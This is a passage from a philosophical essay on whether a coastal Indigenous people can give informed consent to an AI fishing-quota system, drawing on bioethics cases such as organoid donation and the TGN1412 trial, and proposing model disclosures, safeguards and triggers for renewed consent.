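Pistilli and Trevelin use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about personal data. They describe a "consent gap" between what people agree to when they hand over data and what AI systems later do with it. They attribute this gap to three problems.

The scope problem is that a system can produce far more outputs than a person could consider in advance. The voice actor's recordings, for example, could end up being used to endorse a politician. The problem also applies to what a system can infer about people. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to work out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, and later discovered that she was pregnant. Shoppers can know that a shop records their purchases without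 knowing what the shop can infer from them. Similarly, a boat owner might think that catch records only provide information about fish, but if the boat starts going out in bad weather, the company might infer from them that the owner is in debt.

The temporality problem is that people consent at one moment, but their data continues to influence the model. Removing that influence may mean retraining the model from the beginning. Developers can train a model in separate parts so that less needs retraining, but this does not recall outputs already in circulation. The model also changes with further training, and other models may learn from its outputs, so the data's uses move further from what the person agreed to.

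In the autonomy trap, people who consent may reduce their own later choices. Borrowers who share their financial histories help build models that may later restrict their credit. In the fishery, skippers would supply the records from which the system learns to cut their quotas.

The scope problem supports the claim that informed consent is impossible. So does the part of the temporality problem that concerns later versions, because the council would be agreeing to something that does not exist yet. Permanence and the autonomy trap make the decision weightier, but they do not make it uninformed. A patient can give informed consent to an amputation if the surgeon tells her that it is permanent. A proposer can also explain the autonomy trap. Once an adviser has warned the council that the company could use catch records against the skippers who supplied them, the council can refuse or bargain.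 In a separate article on the same research, Pistilli (2025) also retains consent. Her suggestions include involving people again when a system gains new abilities and letting communities govern the use of their collective data.

### Double uncertainty

Pistilli and Trevelin write about companies that usually know more than the people whose data they use, but in frontier biology the experts may know little more than the donors. Scientists use donated cells to grow organoids (small pieces of tissue that partly reproduce an organ) and embryo models, which imitate early embryos. In an abstract for a seminar at Oxford's Ethox Centre, the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai argues that this work involves "double uncertainty". Neither donors nor scientists can fully foresee how researchers will use the material, and they are also unsure how much those uses will matter morally, including which stages of development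 will prove significant.

Sawai calls this ignorance structural, because it comes with working at the frontier of a science. In his view, consent still shows that a donor is willing and helps prevent coercion, but it cannot be an authorisation that respects her autonomy. He therefore places more weight on institutional oversight.

Sawai also rejects dynamic consent as a solution. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* describes this as a system in which donors follow the research through an app or website and can approve or refuse each new use of their samples. It seems to address half of the problem better than he allows, because researchers can describe a new use to the donor before they start. But they cannot tell her whether people will later think that what they made should never have been made.

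An earlier paper that Sawai co-wrote, *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious. It used "double uncertainty" more narrowly, to mean uncertainty about whether brain organoids could become conscious and about which kinds of consciousness would matter morally. Today's organoids lack the long-range connections that one leading theory of consciousness requires, but some might already qualify as conscious under another. The paper held that very high uncertainty "may compromise" consent, but that donors can still validly consent to research on today's simple organoids. It recommended asking donors about each specific project.

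The paper also discusses an interview study of 28 Dutch citizens. Many were willing to donate cells for brain organoids if they had enough information, but moral concerns emerged when the interviewers asked them to consider that the organoids might be conscious. The sample is small, but the result supports the argument from description. People who are content with a proposal may change their minds after hearing of one more possibility, so their contentment is weak evidence that they would accept possibilities nobody has thought of.

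The coastal people face moral uncertainty too. Suppose the system ends the skippers' yearly quarrel over quotas. Some members might welcome the peace, while others might say that the young learned from the quarrel who knew the water and whose word to trust. The council could foresee that the quarrel would end and still not know whether that would be a loss.

### Choices that change the people who make them

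The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from other people's reports. Some experiences also change a person's core preferences. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, does both.

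Unpredictable effects make it hard to apply the usual theory of rational choice, under which people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Someone who doesn't know what an outcome will be like may have no value to assign to it. If the choice will also change her values, she has to decide whether to use her current values or her future ones.

Better forecasting would not help, because living under the system can change people's values enough to reverse how they rank the options. Suppose the council knows exactly what the system will do, and that by the people's present values, adopting it scores −10 and keeping the old way scores 5. After ten years under the system, the people would care more about steady incomes, and by those later values, adopting it scores 8 and keeping the old way scores −2.

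The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining a person's past, present and future values by weighting each. If the council gives its present values a weight of *w* and the later values 1 − *w*, adopting the system scores 8 − 18*w* and keeping the old way scores 7*w* − 2. Adopting the system scores higher only if *w* is below 0.4. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weight, and the company has no standing to choose it for the people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. That objection is much weaker when the subject is a people, because many of its future members really will be other people.

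The part of Paul's argument about what an experience is like carries over to a people only loosely, because a people does not itself have experiences such as tasting durian. Its members do, and they can ask other communities about theirs. But the philosopher Sarah Moss has shown a limit to such evidence. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman cannot conclude that her own chance of finding it so is one half when she may belong to a group for whom it is much lower. Similarly, suppose nine of twelve other ports are glad they adopted the system, and the three that regret it are the only ones where skippers used to settle quotas by argument. The coastal people should then expect regret, even though three-quarters of the other ports are satisfied.

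The part about changing values applies better. If the system gives explanations only in the national language, young fishers may start to discuss quotas in that language, and later find the old names for fishing grounds quaint. Skippers who no longer set quotas may lose the authority that would have made people listen to their objections. Either way, the system could weaken the standards by which an earlier generation would have condemned it, so later satisfaction with it would be poor evidence that the people had chosen well.

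Changes to how the people makes decisions are more serious still. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) has to come through a people's own institutions. If the council gets used to settling disputes with the system's forecasts, then by the time the contract comes up for renewal, the system will have helped shape the procedure for deciding whether to keep it. New parents do not face quite the same problem, because they can decide whether having a child was a good idea without relying on the child.

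The change may also be too gradual for anyone to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a long relationship can be transformative as a whole even if no single step in it is. Ten years of quarterly updates would give the people 40 versions of the system, and perhaps no single update would seem worth objecting to.

Paul's argument supports the limited claim that a council that agrees to better quotas has not also agreed to a new language of business or way of making decisions. If the company or its critics can see such changes coming, the council should decide on them openly. The argument does not show that a people cannot consent to being transformed. Peoples adopt constitutions, convert to religions and change who may vote, and a right to self-determination should allow them to make such changes.

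### Does the argument prove too much?

People marry, communities agree to dams, and patients take new drugs without knowing how these choices will affect them. A post on a BMJ blog argues that informed consent never required people to know who they will become after a major decision. It says they need relevant clinical information that they understand and weigh voluntarily, and that every significant choice involves uncertainty. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* presents the puzzle that informed consent seems impossible when an AI service changes after people accept its terms, yet people seem to give informed consent in other settings where they are just as ignorant.

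If the argument from description would invalidate most marriages, one of its premises is probably false, likely premise 1 in its demanding form. A defender could accept the result and say that spouses do not really consent, but that would be implausible. The defender would also have to say that a people who wanted a dam, after years of study and debate, could not authorise one.

The better defence is that AI is different, but prominent critics tend to describe the difference as one of degree. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked Yampolskiy whether controlling AI was a fundamentally new problem, he called it "an extreme version" of an old one. He said people could never make other people safe, but they had roughly equal power, so a group could control an individual. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly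 calls generative AI "an extreme case" of unregulated experimentation. Neither remark is about the validity of consent, but a difference of degree is hard to reconcile with the claim that consent is impossible by definition.

Three features could make AI relevantly different from the standard counterexamples. The table compares those counterexamples with the quota system and with a general-purpose assistant that the council might use for all its business.

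| | Open-ended use | Change after deployment | Difficulty of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | High | High, as both spouses change | Varies with law, money and children |
| Dam | Low | Low for the structure, higher for the river | Very high |
| New drug in a trial | Low, with a set dose and purpose | None in the drug itself | Usually low, though harm may last |
| Quota system | Fairly low | High, with a new version each quarter | Low for the software, high for lost skills and fish stocks |
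| General-purpose assistant | High | High | Grows as the council comes to rely on it |

The argument from description depends mostly on use being open-ended, but AI systems vary greatly in how open-ended their use is. The council could form a reasonable idea of the uses of a program that sets quotas for four species, but not those of an assistant that drafts its letters, summarises its meetings and advises on its disputes. Marriage is just as open-ended, but spouses can usually object as they go along and expect an answer.

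The strongest reason to treat AI separately is that it can change after deployment. If a manufacturer altered a drug every three months, the drug would need new trials, and a patient's consent to the first formula would not cover later ones. Spouses change too, but neither can remotely alter the marriage overnight, whereas the company can do something close to that with the quota system. This shows that the people's consent to one version does not cover the next, but it does not show that they cannot consent to any version.

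Difficulty of withdrawal is the feature that least distinguishes AI from other technologies, since a dam is harder to remove than most software. It also has little to do with whether consent is informed, because a population can understand that a choice is permanent. Permanence does make ignorance more harmful, because the population cannot correct a mistake once it learns the facts.

AI therefore differs from the counterexamples in degree, and some systems differ far more than others. The argument from description succeeds in showing that a blanket agreement to an open-ended system, which its owner can alter at will, is not informed consent. The argument is much weaker when people agree to a specified version with a narrow purpose. It is a separate question whether they can consent to the effects that remain unpredictable by knowingly accepting the uncertainty. In *Embryo futures and stem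 cell research*, staff at British fertility clinics describe giving embryo donors roughly that choice, asking them to accept "informed uncertainty" or not donate.

### Invalid consent and wrongful deployment

Yampolskiy concludes that "this experiment can never be run ethically" because nobody can consent to it. This conclusion also requires the premise that it is always wrong to deploy a system without the valid consent of the people it affects.

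It is not always wrong to do something that affects people without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that governments change traffic rules, which affects how many people die on the roads, without asking each citizen. Many physicians also defend trials of emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent in time, because emergency medicine could not otherwise progress. Someone who accepts these practices can agree that consent to an AI system is impossible and still deny that deploying it is wrong.

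For the coastal people, however, the premise is close to true, because the UN Expert Mechanism's standard requires their consent to a system that decides who may fish. If the council cannot validly consent to the quota system, the company has little other basis for going ahead. Whether the proposal then counts as refused depends on who bears the burden of proof. A system that only translated public notices into the people's language would be much easier to justify without formal consent.

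Valid consent does not make deployment right either. Kataoka and colleagues point out that a donor's consent cannot by itself justify harm to third parties, which in their case might be the organoids. Even if the council understood and accepted every risk to its own fishery, it would have no authority to accept a collapse of the fish stock on behalf of the neighbouring port.

The two conclusions should also be kept apart because the company could exploit the first. It might argue that if nobody could give informed consent to the system, it is unreasonable to demand it, and a state regulator should decide instead. Sawai's shift from donors to institutions is sensible for frozen cells in a laboratory, but on the coast it could return decisions about Indigenous waters to the kind of outside authority that FPIC was meant to restrain.

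## The view that disclosing the uncertainty is enough

On this view, people can knowingly accept an uncertain outcome. Farmers plant crops without knowing the weather, and volunteers join expeditions that may fail. The council can likewise make its own decision without knowing what will happen, so the company only has to disclose the uncertainty.

Disclosing uncertainty means telling people what is not known, why, and what could reduce the uncertainty. A company that says only "we cannot predict how families will respond" has done only the first. The council still can't tell whether the company looked and found nothing or never looked.

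### The challenge of ignorance

Bioethicists have debated a medical version of this problem, called the challenge of ignorance. The challenge is that some treatments involve so much irreducible ignorance that no patient can give informed consent to them. Irreducible ignorance is ignorance that a person can remove only by having the treatment. Dodds and Jones made an early version of the argument about surrogacy in 1989. They asked how a woman could give fully informed consent to part with a child when she cannot know before the pregnancy how attached she will become to it.

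Daniel Villiger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, rejects the challenge. His work on how consent can remain valid under irreducible ignorance drew published responses, including one by Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*. Villiger first argues that a doctor who tells the woman everything there is to know about surrogacy, including that nobody can foresee her feelings, has met the duty to disclose. If her consent still fails, it is because she does not understand enough.

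Villiger bases part of his answer on evidence from people with a rare condition who want a healthy limb amputated. Many of them rehearse by tying up a leg and getting around on crutches. In one study, 21 people who had the amputation were very happy with their bodies afterwards, and the result was more or less what they had expected. Villiger infers that people can sometimes learn enough about a life-changing treatment from experiences that resemble it. The study is small, and people who wanted an operation enough to get one are not typical patients. Still, the coastal people could rehearse too, by spending an evening arguing over the quotas the system would have set last year.

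Villiger's main argument concerns how much a patient has to understand. Millum and Bromwich require only that patients understand that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. Edward Jacobs, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, requires much more. He thinks a patient must be able to judge whether a treatment fits her values, and she can't do that if she can't know how it will affect her outlook until she has taken the drug. Tom Beauchamp's standard, that the patient understand the material facts, lies between the two. Villiger argues that a patient can meet Beauchamp's standard by understanding that certain outcomes are possible and that nobody can tell her what they would be like.

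He gives three arguments for this reading. First, nobody can have a duty to disclose what nobody knows. Second, the requirement of understanding developed to narrow the gap between doctor and patient, and a frank doctor has narrowed it as far as anyone can. Third, if ignorance invalidated consent, doctors would have to refuse these treatments to patients who wanted them, so a rule meant to protect patients' choices would take some of those choices away.

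The point about duty is the weakest of these. It shows that the doctor is blameless, but a patient can fail to understand without anyone being to blame, as in Dougherty's case of a patient and a medic who share no language.

The argument about the gap in knowledge is stronger, and it fits some of the fishery's unknowns well. The company knows no more than the council about whether families will go on sharing crews, so once it admits this, neither side has an advantage. But the argument works only when both sides are equally ignorant because neither has any way to find out, so a company that skipped a six-week study cannot use it.

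The point about choice applies to the people as a whole, though not to the families who voted against the system.

In a companion argument about psychedelic therapy, *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) says that patients often know enough to consent because they know that they want to change their present state and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. The council may be in a similar position if the coastal people's fish stocks are collapsing, but if the fishery works tolerably well, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to refuse. The council would also need evidence that the system is effective, and an admission of ignorance does not provide it.

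Another reply is that the person who consents keeps control of what follows. *The trip is not the transformation* (Caporuscio, 2026) argues that a psychedelic session doesn't transform anyone by itself. Lasting change comes from many small decisions that the patient makes afterwards with a clear head, so the person who signed the form is still the one choosing. I find this reply the most useful for AI because it identifies something to protect, namely the clear-headed decisions people make afterwards.

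In the fishery, the system itself would make 20,000 of those later decisions a year. The council could keep the important ones by insisting on its own vote before each update takes effect.

### Drugs that nobody has taken before

Medicine already relies on consent to uncertainty. In a first-in-human trial, volunteers take a drug that has been tested only in laboratories and animals. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, researchers must clearly communicate a trial's risks and uncertainties, along with the measures for preventing and limiting harm. However, *Informed consent and risk communication challenges in antimicrobial clinical trials*, a review of earlier research, reports concerns that true informed consent may be unachievable, partly because researchers may not know the specific risks when they run the trial.

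The trial of TGN1412 in London in March 2006 shows how much depends on those protective measures. The German company TeGenero had designed the antibody to stimulate immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Six healthy men received it and two others received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated without apparent harm. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction, and within a day they were critically ill with failing organs. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

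Commentators later disputed how frank the consent form had been. But even a perfectly frank form could have left the men in intensive care. The researchers could have told them that no human had ever taken the drug, that it was meant to activate the immune system, and that tests in monkeys might not predict its effects on them, and the men could have been harmed even if they fully understood all of this.

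The British government appointed an expert group, chaired by Gordon Duff, to draw lessons from the trial. The group estimated that the starting dose would have occupied about 90 per cent of the receptors the drug was aimed at. For drugs of this kind, it recommended working up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of working down from the dose that animals tolerate. It also recommended that researchers treat one volunteer first and watch for a reaction before treating the next. If they had waited a few hours in this trial, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six.

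The group pressed developers and regulators to share unpublished safety results. It had learned of an unpublished experiment, done about ten years earlier, in which one person became unwell after receiving an antibody that acted on CD28 and two other receptors. So some of what looked like ignorance in 2006 was information that had never reached the people who needed it, and some was a calculation that nobody had acted on. A consent form that called all of this "unknown" would have misled the volunteers about why it was unknown.

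### A model disclosure for the fishery

Suppose the company has done its six-week study of past catches, and the other port has agreed to release its results. The table shows what the company could tell the council under the seven headings of the UN's 2005 list. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Fact | Range | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nature, size, pace, reversibility, scope | Quotas for four species, 20,000 decisions a year, a new version each quarter. The company can switch the software off in a day | An overfished stock would need 4 to 12 years to recover | Whether anyone could still set quotas by argument after ten years |
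| (b) Reasons | The company wants fees, catch data and a showcase for other customers | Its expected income from the contract | What a future owner of the company would want |
| (c) Duration | The contract runs for ten years | The company will use the catch records for 2 to 5 years afterwards | How long the effects on skills and customs would last |
| (d) Areas affected | The fishing grounds marked on the map | Between 5 and 20 per cent of trips would move to other grounds | How boats from the neighbouring port would respond |
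| (e) Likely impact | In the other port, boats under ten metres lost 12 per cent of their quota in the first year | Here they would lose 4 to 15 per cent, and the system would set 100 to 400 seriously wrong quotas a year | Whether families would go on sharing crews, and whether the young would still want to fish |
| (f) Personnel | Two local staff, and the engineers named in the contract | Three to six outside contractors in the first year | Who would maintain the system in its eighth year |
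| (g) Procedures | What data the company collects, how to appeal, and who can order a shutdown | An appeal takes 3 to 10 days | What an emergency that nobody has imagined would require |

The study has narrowed one important range, the number of wrong quotas a year, from 20–1,000 to 100–400. The council should still ask how the company arrived at each range, because old catch records can't show how skippers would react to the system.

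Each entry in the last column needs an explanation of why it is unknown and what could be done about it. For shared crews, the reason might be that no port with this custom has used the system. The company could learn part of the answer by spending a few evenings asking the families how they would divide a quota that belongs to one boat, but the rest would emerge only once the system was in use.

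The seven items leave out several things that the council needs in order to judge the other entries:

- **How the company tested the system.** The council needs to know which version it tested, on which boats and seasons, and what the test could not detect.
- **Who did the testing.** An adviser who works for the people should be able to repeat part of it, choosing the cases herself.
- **How past forecasts fared.** Suppose the company made 20 forecasts before earlier deployments, each with a range that it expected to be right nine times in ten. About 18 outcomes should have fallen inside the ranges. If only 11 did, the council should treat the ranges in the table as too narrow.
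- **What an update may change.** The company might promise that no update will alter the total catch or add a species, and admit that any update may change how the system treats small boats.
- **Who pays for harm that nobody foresaw.** The answer should include any cap on the company's liability.

Test results also have to be relevant to what people want to know. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. An early study there gave it a score of 0.84, which means that for a randomly chosen pair of people, one with tuberculosis and one without, the software rates the one with tuberculosis as more likely to have it 84 per cent of the time. A patient would rather know how often the software clears someone who is ill, which she can't work out from the score. Brown and Yamoah say that patients do not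 learn the error rate, or even that software has read their X-ray.

Brown and Yamoah propose that patients should at least hear, in their own language, that a computer system analysed their data, that it relies on learned patterns and not on individual clinical judgement, and that they may ask for a human to review the result. A health worker could say this aloud. These proposals are hypotheses, which they have not tested on patients. The coastal people's council would need far more detail, but a short spoken version might serve a skipper who has just received his quota well.

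### How people respond to stated uncertainty

A company might worry that a table with so many unknowns would make people trust it less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a version of this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 participants figures such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

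This is encouraging for the ranges in the table but less so for the unknowns, which have no numbers. The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone reading about unemployment can accept a wide range more easily than a skipper with a boat loan to repay.

A later study suggests that companies can lose by being candid. Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, gave 2,140 Americans information about eye protection. Those told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than those told nothing about its quality. Those told that the evidence was of high quality responded much like those told nothing. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so a candid company could lose a contract to a rival that keeps quiet. The council can prevent this by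 requiring the same disclosure from every bidder. Lower trust is also the right response to weak evidence, so a company that loses trust by disclosing it has no grounds for complaint.

People can be told about uncertainty without understanding it. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* cites a study of experimental cancer trials in which around 80 per cent of patients did not understand that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. This is a serious problem for the view that disclosing uncertainty is enough, because the uncertainty is what these patients were supposed to be accepting. Before a vote, the council's adviser could ask members to explain in their own words what the company does not know, and if most of them can't, the company needs to explain it further.

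People may also understand the uncertainty and still dislike it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Researchers and developers who involve communities in building AI said that the people they work with are nervous because the outcomes of AI systems are unknown. These researchers and developers therefore try to build trust to supplement the information they can give. One, who was developing tools for farmers, brought in agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers, as mediators.

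The evidence is second-hand, because it comes from the practitioners rather than the nervous participants. It also doesn't establish what the trust is for. A mediator who knows the farmers may discover what they are afraid of and get the design changed, but one who only calms them down removes a reasonable response to the facts without adding information. In the fishery, the people should choose and pay any mediator themselves.

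### Blanket warnings and liability

Critics can point out that "anything may happen" also discloses uncertainty. It is true whatever the system does, so it doesn't help the council choose between this system, a rival system and no system. Similarly, a forecast of between 0 and 20,000 wrong quotas a year could never prove false, but nobody could use it to plan a season.

A mild warning can be as uninformative as a sweeping one. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a woman who had worked as a content moderator. Recruiters showed her samples and told her that the job might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She could tell from the warning that something unpleasant might come up, but not how bad it could be.

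Blanket warnings may also shift responsibility. If the council signs a statement that the effects are unpredictable, the company may later argue that the people accepted whatever happened. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) object to a similar use of consent in hospitals in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. They argue that a doctor who has credible reason to think an AI tool is faulty cannot make its use acceptable by asking the patient to agree to it, because patients cannot assess or repair such faults. A hospital should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which uses require the patient's consent.

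Spector-Bagdady and London's example of a tool that patients cannot opt out of is an automated sepsis-risk warning built into a hospital's records. An individual skipper would be in much the same position, because he couldn't opt out of the quotas. But the people as a whole could refuse the quotas, and they might reasonably decide to try a poorly tested system if the fishery was failing anyway. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument should not take that choice away from a self-governing people, though it does mean that the company cannot treat the people's agreement as evidence that the system is good enough.

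The objection succeeds against blanket warnings but not against the model disclosure, which rules out many possibilities and can turn out to be wrong. The worry about liability needs a separate remedy. The council can agree that nobody knows how families will respond without accepting liability if they respond badly. If the company asks for one signature covering both, the council's lawyer should separate them.

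### Accepting a risk with no known worst case

It is hard to see how anyone can accept a gamble without some idea of what they might lose. Suppose the system would bring the fishery an extra $300,000 a year, and the worst it could do is ruin one season, at a cost of $2 million. In purely financial terms, the system is worth having as long as the yearly chance of a ruined season is below 300,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 15 per cent. The council may not know the probability, but it can ask people who know the fish stocks whether a ruined season every seven years or so is plausible.

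If the worst case would cost $30 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. At $300 million it is 0.1 per cent. If nobody can put any limit on the loss, no threshold above zero is safe, and the council would have to be certain that the harm could not occur, which is impossible under deep uncertainty. The council therefore has much less need for a probability if it can put a limit on the worst case.

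A company that cannot forecast a system's effects can sometimes still limit them by design. The experts who reviewed the TGN1412 trial similarly recommended smaller first doses and dosing one volunteer at a time. In the fishery, the people's own biologists could set a total catch that the system may never exceed. The contract could also limit how far an update may cut any boat's quota, though the council should check how the cuts compound. With a limit of 10 per cent a quarter, four maximum cuts would leave a boat with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of its quota. To keep the yearly loss to 10 per cent, the quarterly limit would have to be about 2.6 per cent.

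No contract can limit the loss of the skippers' authority in this way, or the number of young people who give up fishing. A defender of the view might answer that people marry and have children without any guaranteed limit on how badly it could go. But those people have watched other marriages and families, including unhappy ones, and have a rough sense of the worst that usually happens. Few communities have lived for long under an AI system that governs their livelihood, so the council has little such experience to draw on.

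The council may still decide to accept such effects. It would then be relying less on the company's disclosure than on its own judgement of how well the people could cope if things went badly. The council knows far more about that than the company does.

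## The view that safeguards and a right to withdraw can stand in for missing information

People cope better with a bad outcome if they can spot trouble early, stop the system and get compensation for anyone it harms. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, the philosopher Etye Steinberg argues that institutions can also affect whether consent was valid in the first place. He says that "radical ignorance", which arises when nobody can know what an AI service will later become, undermines consent in some settings but not in others. In his view, people can validly consent with imperfect information where institutions protect their autonomy.

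### What a hospital has that a platform lacks

In his research profile, Steinberg describes the protections as "background" norms. A patient benefits from such norms without negotiating for them or even knowing about them. She can't follow what a surgeon does during an operation, but if the surgeon finds something unexpected that isn't urgent, he is supposed to close up and ask her. Someone who clicks "I agree" on an online platform may know just as little about what comes next, and usually nobody is obliged to stop and ask them.

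Comparing the two settings suggests which protections matter, and how little of this the fishery company's first offer contained.

| Protection | Hospital | Online platform | Quota system as first offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to serve the person's interests | Doctors owe one to the patient | The operator answers mainly to its owners | The company owes the people what the contract states |
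| Independent checks | Regulators license drugs and staff | Often none before a change goes live | None |
| A new request for a new act | Usual, except in emergencies | Continued use often counts as acceptance | None, despite quarterly updates |
| Refusing one thing and keeping the rest | A patient can decline surgery and still get care | Often all or nothing | No skipper can opt out |
| A remedy for harm | Complaints and negligence claims | The terms often limit liability | Capped liability |

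*IAC* (2021), a framework for giving patients a say over medical AI, would strengthen the fourth protection. It proposes that patients who decline an AI tool should have a non-AI equivalent, and that patients who accept it should still be able to stop the developer from using their data to train updates. On the coast, the company would have to let the people use the quota system without having their catch records used to improve it for other ports.

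For a right to withdraw to be meaningful, an alternative to the AI system has to exist in practice. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* calls consent "de facto meaningless" if a government introduces AI into welfare or policing and keeps no other system running.

Hospitals don't always provide these protections. Brown and Yamoah point out that patients in sub-Saharan Africa sometimes reach diagnostic AI directly through a phone, with no built-in notice of what is analysing their data. Even in well-funded hospitals, doctors who are meant to catch the software's mistakes may miss them. *Consent All the Way Down* criticises a proposal by Mello, Char and Xu for deciding when to tell patients about AI tools, because the proposal relies on human oversight to catch errors while listing reasons why that oversight is unreliable. So defenders of the institutional approach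 cannot assume that consent is valid just because a patient gave it in a clinic.

### Whether protection can repair consent

James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not make a person's decision any less autonomous, but it can undermine her consent, which requires more knowledge than autonomy does. If he is right, ignorance does not threaten the autonomy that institutions protect, and protecting it does not repair the consent.

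A defender of the institutional approach can reply that good institutions also limit what the other party may do with a vague permission. A patient who tells her surgeon "do whatever you need to" has in effect authorised only what a competent surgeon would do for her condition, because law and professional custom rule out anything else. She is therefore ignorant about a much smaller range of possible acts. A cap on the total catch would narrow the company's permission in the same way.

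The strength of this reply depends on why consent should be informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several purposes, including protection from harm, the prevention of abuse, trust and non-domination, which means not living under someone else's unchecked power. Safeguards serve the first two well, since a properly tested drug is safer whether or not the patient understands the tests. They do less for non-domination. If a people's fishery is safe only because a distant regulator happens to be conscientious, that people still depends on the regulator.

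Spector-Bagdady and London note that many medical decisions rest on benefit to patients and on justice rather than on the patient's autonomy. On that view, hospital safeguards may justify treating people who have agreed to very little, but they do not show that those people agreed to more. Similarly, a state inspection could make the quota system safer without making it something the people chose.

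According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, consent to a proposal is valid only if it is free, prior and informed, and the people has explicitly agreed. A safeguard cannot replace any of these conditions. But it can make it reasonable for a people to consent to a small step on limited information, as long as the company has to return with more information before the next step.

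### Consent as a process

On this view, the council does not have to know in January what the spring version will do, because it can decide again in spring. In its 2018 study, the Expert Mechanism says that the UN Declaration "does not envision a single moment or action" but dialogue and negotiation from planning through to follow-up. It calls for consent to be "ongoing", with opportunities and requirements for review and renewal that the parties set themselves. Agreements should also provide for monitoring that involves the Indigenous people concerned, and for ways to settle disputes.

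A 2005 United Nations workshop applied free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to every stage of a project, from assessment to closure. For an AI system, those stages would run from the choice of training data, through every update, to what happens to the data and the model after the contract ends.

Neither text gives a people an unlimited right to change its mind. Under the workshop's narrow provision, consent "may" be revoked after a determination that the elements of FPIC were not respected. This would help the coastal people if the company had hidden the results from the other port, but probably not if the company had been honest and the council came to dislike the system. The 2018 study cites a UN business guide under which peoples may revoke consent "in some circumstances", without settling which ones. By contrast, nearly all research studies let participants revoke consent at any time,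 according to Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* If the coastal people want that right, they should have it written into the contract.

Some AI practitioners already treat consent as ongoing. Ajmani and colleagues found that many practitioners remind participants that they can withdraw, and some ask participants to reaffirm their consent after working with them. But one developer said that a lot of AI projects do not require consent because the field is so new. In genetics, *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) recommends that researchers who obtain broad consent to future research also take steps to reduce risk and keep participants informed.

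Taking part in a process can also make it unclear whether anyone consented. In a case about the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. Similarly, if the coastal council attends monthly meetings about the quota system for two years, the company may call that consent. The contract should therefore state that only a recorded vote counts as consent, and that the council can take part in monitoring without approving anything.

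### Events that reopen the decision

A promise to "keep talking" gives the council little control unless the contract specifies when the company must ask again. The company should ask for the people's consent again after at least four kinds of event, each of which makes the description they agreed to outdated or doubtful.

| Event | Who could detect it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
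| A new version | The people's adviser, by comparing the running software with the approved copy | The new version | The last version the council approved |
| A new use, such as selling catch data to an insurer | An auditor with access to the company's data logs | The new use | The uses already approved |
| An incident, such as opening a spawning ground | Probably skippers on the water | Decisions of that kind | Closures and quotas set by the people's own biologists |
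| A missed forecast, such as small boats losing more than the predicted 15 per cent | A statistician who works for the people | Further cuts to those boats | Their previous quotas, within the total catch limit |

The company should report all four, but the council cannot rely on it to do so. If the software runs only on the company's servers, nobody on the coast can tell whether an engineer has changed it. The adviser therefore needs direct access to the running version. She also needs a definition of a "seriously wrong" quota that both sides accepted before the first season.

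Missed forecasts are harder to detect than new versions. In the model disclosure, the company predicted that at most 400 of 20,000 quotas a year, or 2 per cent, would be seriously wrong. Suppose the adviser checks 300 randomly chosen decisions each quarter and raises the alarm if she finds 11 or more errors. At a true rate of 2 per cent, she would expect 6 errors and raise a false alarm in about 4 per cent of quarters. If the rate had doubled to 4 per cent, she would expect 12 errors and raise the alarm about two times in three. By then, the company would already have issued about 200 wrong quotas that quarter. These figures assume that errors are independent, and the check would be less dependable if they clustered. A larger sample would help but cost more.

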